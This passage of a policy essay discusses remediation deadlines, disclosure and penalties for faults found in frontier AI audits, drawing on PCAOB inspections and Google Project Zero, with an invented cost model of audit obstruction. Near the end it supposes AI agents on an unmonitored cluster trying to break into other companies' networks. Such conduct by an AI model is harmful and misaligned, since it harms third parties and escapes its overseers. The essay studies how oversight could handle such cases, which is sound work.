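The staff check whether the firm has changed anything, whether the change addresses the criticism, and whether it is broad enough, in use and effective. If the work can't be finished within a year, the firm can still pass by showing serious progress and a plan with milestones.

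These tests make it harder for a firm to resolve a criticism with a token response. The PCAOB's *Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a staff discussion paper covering 34 firms, describes responses that failed, such as training that only two of seven reviewing partners attended and an unsupported assertion that all staff took due care. Training rarely sufficed for a complex or repeated criticism unless the firm also introduced new tools, monitoring or staffing.

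Many firms miss the deadline. In 2024 the Board made decisions on 101 inspection reports, and in about 34 per cent of cases the firm had left at least one criticism unaddressed, according to PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). This figure somewhat overstates the failures, because it includes firms that fixed most of their faults. It also doesn't show how many faults firms would have fixed without the threat of publication.

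The PCAOB does carry out its threat to publish. In March 2026, for example, it released withheld parts of one firm's report (PCAOB, 2026). Researchers disagree about how much publication hurts firms. Some have found that firms earn lower fees afterwards, while others have found no sign that clients leave, perhaps because clients already knew about the criticisms.

Keeping corrected faults secret also makes it hard to judge the regulator. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) describes astonishing improvements in the inspection results of the four largest accounting firms. The firms may have become much better, or political pressure may have made the PCAOB more lenient. The article concludes that any answer is speculative because the PCAOB's internal processes are not public. People would have the same reason to doubt an overseer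 of AI developers if it alone decided whether developers had fixed their faults.

### Ninety days for software flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software often tell the company privately and give it time to prepare a fix (a patch) before publishing. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, gives companies 90 days. Under its *90+30 policy*, if the company releases a patch in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the release, which gives users time to install it. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, unless the company has asked for a grace period and will have a patch within 14 more days.

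Companies meet these deadlines much more often than accounting firms meet theirs:

- By February 2015, companies had fixed 85 per cent of 154 flaws within 90 days, according to Google (2015). The 154 were all flaws that companies had fixed by then, so the figure leaves out any that they had not.
- Willis (2020), writing for Project Zero, put the share of reports fixed within the deadline at 97.7 per cent.
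- Of 376 flaws reported from 2019 to 2021, companies had fixed 93.4 per cent, declined to fix 3.7 per cent and left 2.9 per cent open, as Neowin's *Google Project Zero detected the most vulnerabilities in Microsoft products recently* reports. This counts late fixes too, and a few of the open cases had not yet reached their deadline.

These are Google's own figures, and Google has no comparison group of companies without a deadline. Software companies also have other reasons to fix flaws quickly, since criminals may find the same ones. But the figures show that 90 days is usually long enough to repair a well-defined technical fault. The PCAOB deals with faults in how an organisation works, which take longer to correct and are harder to check.

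### Deadlines for AI findings

A frontier audit can uncover either kind of fault. Extending monitoring software to the research cluster in the earlier example is closer to a patch, so 90 days seems reasonable. If the auditor finds that managers routinely overrule safety staff, the developer may need a year to fix the problem, with interim milestones.

Project Zero can publish without permission because it finds the flaws itself. An auditor who works inside a developer usually can't, so the contract or the law has to authorise publication before the audit begins. Otherwise the developer can let the deadline pass and then refuse consent. Longpre and colleagues, who proposed a safe harbour in 2024 for outsiders who test public models, already assume that researchers follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws. A fixed deadline could be one of those rules.

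If an accounting firm fixes a problem in time, the criticism stays secret for good, which gives the firm a strong reason to act. A software company's flaw is published even after a timely fix, but only once customers have had a chance to protect themselves, and other companies can learn from the mistake. A frontier AI scheme could keep most of both benefits by publishing corrected faults once a year, in general terms and without naming the developer. Even if readers guessed who it was, a fault corrected months earlier would be unlikely to do the developer much harm.

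### An invented example of the costs

Suppose that an auditor finds a weak safeguard and that correcting it would cost the developer $40 million. All the figures in this example are invented. If the developer leaves the fault in place past the deadline, there is a 0.3 probability that publication causes it $100 million in losses, and a 0.05 probability that an overseer fines it $600 million. The expected cost of each threat is its size multiplied by its probability:

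- Publicity: 0.3 × $100 million = $30 million
- Fine: 0.05 × $600 million = $30 million

A developer that cares only about its expected costs would not spend $40 million to correct the fault if it faced either threat alone. If it faces both, leaving the fault costs an expected $60 million, so correcting it saves $20 million. The main argument for combining the two threats is that neither has to be strong enough by itself to make the correction worthwhile.

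### When refusing the audit is cheaper

The developer can also keep the auditor from finding the fault. Suppose it already knows about the weak safeguard, expects an honest audit to find it, and can hide it completely by refusing access to certain logs. If the audit found the fault, the developer would choose to correct it, at a cost of $40 million. If refusing access carries a 50% chance of a $50 million penalty, the expected cost of refusal is $25 million. The developer therefore expects to save $15 million by obstructing the audit and leaving the safeguard uncorrected.

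Let C be the cost of correcting a fault, P the total expected penalty for leaving it, and R the expected penalty for refusing access. In general, the developer gains by obstructing the audit whenever R is less than both C and P. Stronger penalties for faults can therefore make obstruction more attractive. When publicity was the only threat, an honest audit cost the developer $30 million, so an expected penalty of $35 million for refusal would have been enough to secure access. Adding the fine raises the cost of an honest audit to $40 million, so the same penalty is too small.

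Changing the numbers shows how fragile the result is. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Change to the example | Expected publicity cost | Expected fine | Total | Cost of correction | Does correcting pay? | Refusal penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 60 | 40 | Yes | 40 |
| Probability of costly publicity falls to 0.1 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 40 | No difference | 40 |
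| Probability of a fine falls to 0.025 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 40 | Barely | 40 |
| Both probabilities fall | 10 | 15 | 25 | 40 | No | 25 |
| Probability of a fine rises to 0.1 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 40 | Yes | 40 |
| Correction costs twice as much | 30 | 30 | 60 | 80 | No | 60 |

The probability of a fine can shift without any change in the law. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 37 PCAOB enforcement actions in 2025, 27 per cent fewer than the year before. Fewer actions might reflect fewer violations, but a developer that saw such a fall could reasonably expect a lower risk of being fined.

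A developer can also hide many faults with one refusal. If auditors would find five weak safeguards in the logs, each costing the developer $40 million, an honest audit would cost it $200 million, and an expected refusal penalty of $50 million would be too small to deter refusal. A fixed penalty for refusing access therefore works worst against the developers with the most to hide. Illinois's $1 million maximum for a first violation would be far too low even in the simplest version of the example. The proposed FRONTIER Act's penalty of $1 million a day would exceed $40 million after 40 days, if the developer were certain to pay it.

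Accounting law has heavier penalties than a fixed fine. If a firm refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the PCAOB can suspend or revoke the registration it needs to audit listed companies. When a foreign government prevents the PCAOB from inspecting a company's auditor for two years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in that company's shares on American exchanges. This gives the company a strong reason to find an auditor the PCAOB can inspect.

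An AI law could similarly bar a developer from releasing its next model until the auditor has had the required access. A milder rule would treat each question the developer prevents the auditor from answering as a serious, uncorrected finding. In the original example, refusing access would then cost the developer an expected $60 million, more than the $40 million for an honest audit. Either rule would be unfair if the auditor had asked for something it didn't need, so an overseer or arbitrator would have to settle disputes over access quickly.

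### What the sum leaves out

The developer counts only its own losses. If the weak safeguard carries a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 billion of harm to other people, the expected harm is $100 million. Fixing the safeguard would be worthwhile for society even if it cost $80 million, but a developer facing $60 million in expected penalties would not pay that much. Overseers should therefore base penalties on the possible harm to other people as well as the cost of the fix.

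Engineers who know about the fault may threaten to leave, which gives the developer a reason not to ignore it. Where the law protects them, they may also tell an overseer what the missing logs contain, which makes obstruction less likely to succeed.

The audit finding may be wrong. A developer that sees an even chance of overturning it before any penalty applies would expect half the penalties, or $30 million, and might wait instead of paying for the correction. A developer that expects to lose a justified appeal might spend $40 million on a safeguard that was already adequate. The deadline should therefore leave time for a quick challenge, without letting the developer use a weak challenge to delay the correction.

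The two losses are also unlikely to be independent. Their expected costs can still be added, as long as each probability and each loss is right overall. But publication may prompt officials to act. If it raised the probability of a fine from 0.05 to 0.08, the expected fine would be $48 million and the total $78 million. The losses can also overlap, since some customers who would leave after a fine may have already left because of the bad publicity.

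Whether a fine and costly publicity are independent also affects the chance that the developer suffers both and loses $700 million. That chance is 1.5 per cent if they are independent and 5 per cent if a fine only ever follows costly publicity. The expected cost is $60 million either way. If a $700 million loss would bankrupt the developer, it has more reason to correct the fault than the expected cost alone would give it.

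### Findings too dangerous to publish

A threat to publish is weak if the developer knows that the auditor won't carry it out. For example, if the finding is a method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon, the developer can expect the auditor to withhold it even if the deadline passes.

The auditor could announce that the fault exists without describing it. Project Zero began a trial of this in July 2025 (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the names of the company and the product, the date of the report and the deadline. It withholds technical details that would help an attacker. The trial is meant mainly for companies that build on the faulty product and need to know that a fix is coming. Willis admits that the early notice may bring other companies unwelcome attention.

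For a dangerous AI finding, the notice could state that an auditor had reported a serious fault in a developer's safeguards against biological misuse, and that the developer had until 1 March to correct it. If the developer missed the deadline, the auditor could say so, and an overseer with the full report could decide what to do. This notice would probably put less pressure on the developer than a detailed report. In the invented example, if it halved the probability of costly publicity to 0.15, the total expected penalty would fall to $45 million. Correcting the fault would still cost slightly less than that, but only because the penalty includes the fine.

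Publishing an attack method may be unsafe even after the developer fixes the flaw. Attacks developed on one model sometimes work on others, so the auditor should warn other developers before releasing the details. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can update it for everyone at once, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Waiting another 30 days to publish would do little to protect people from the copies still in use, so the auditor may have to keep the method private indefinitely.

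### Faults too urgent to wait

A 90-day deadline is too long if the flaw is already causing harm. When Project Zero finds that attackers are using a flaw against people, it gives the company seven days to release a patch, with a possible three-day extension.

Even seven days may be too long for an AI system. If agents on the unmonitored cluster were already trying to break into other companies' networks, the auditor should tell the developer and the overseer immediately, and the developer should stop the agents before working on a permanent fix. The companies under attack also need a warning the same day, with enough detail to defend themselves, even if the public has to wait for the full finding. If confidentiality terms require the auditor to get the developer's permission first, the agents could break in before those companies are warned.
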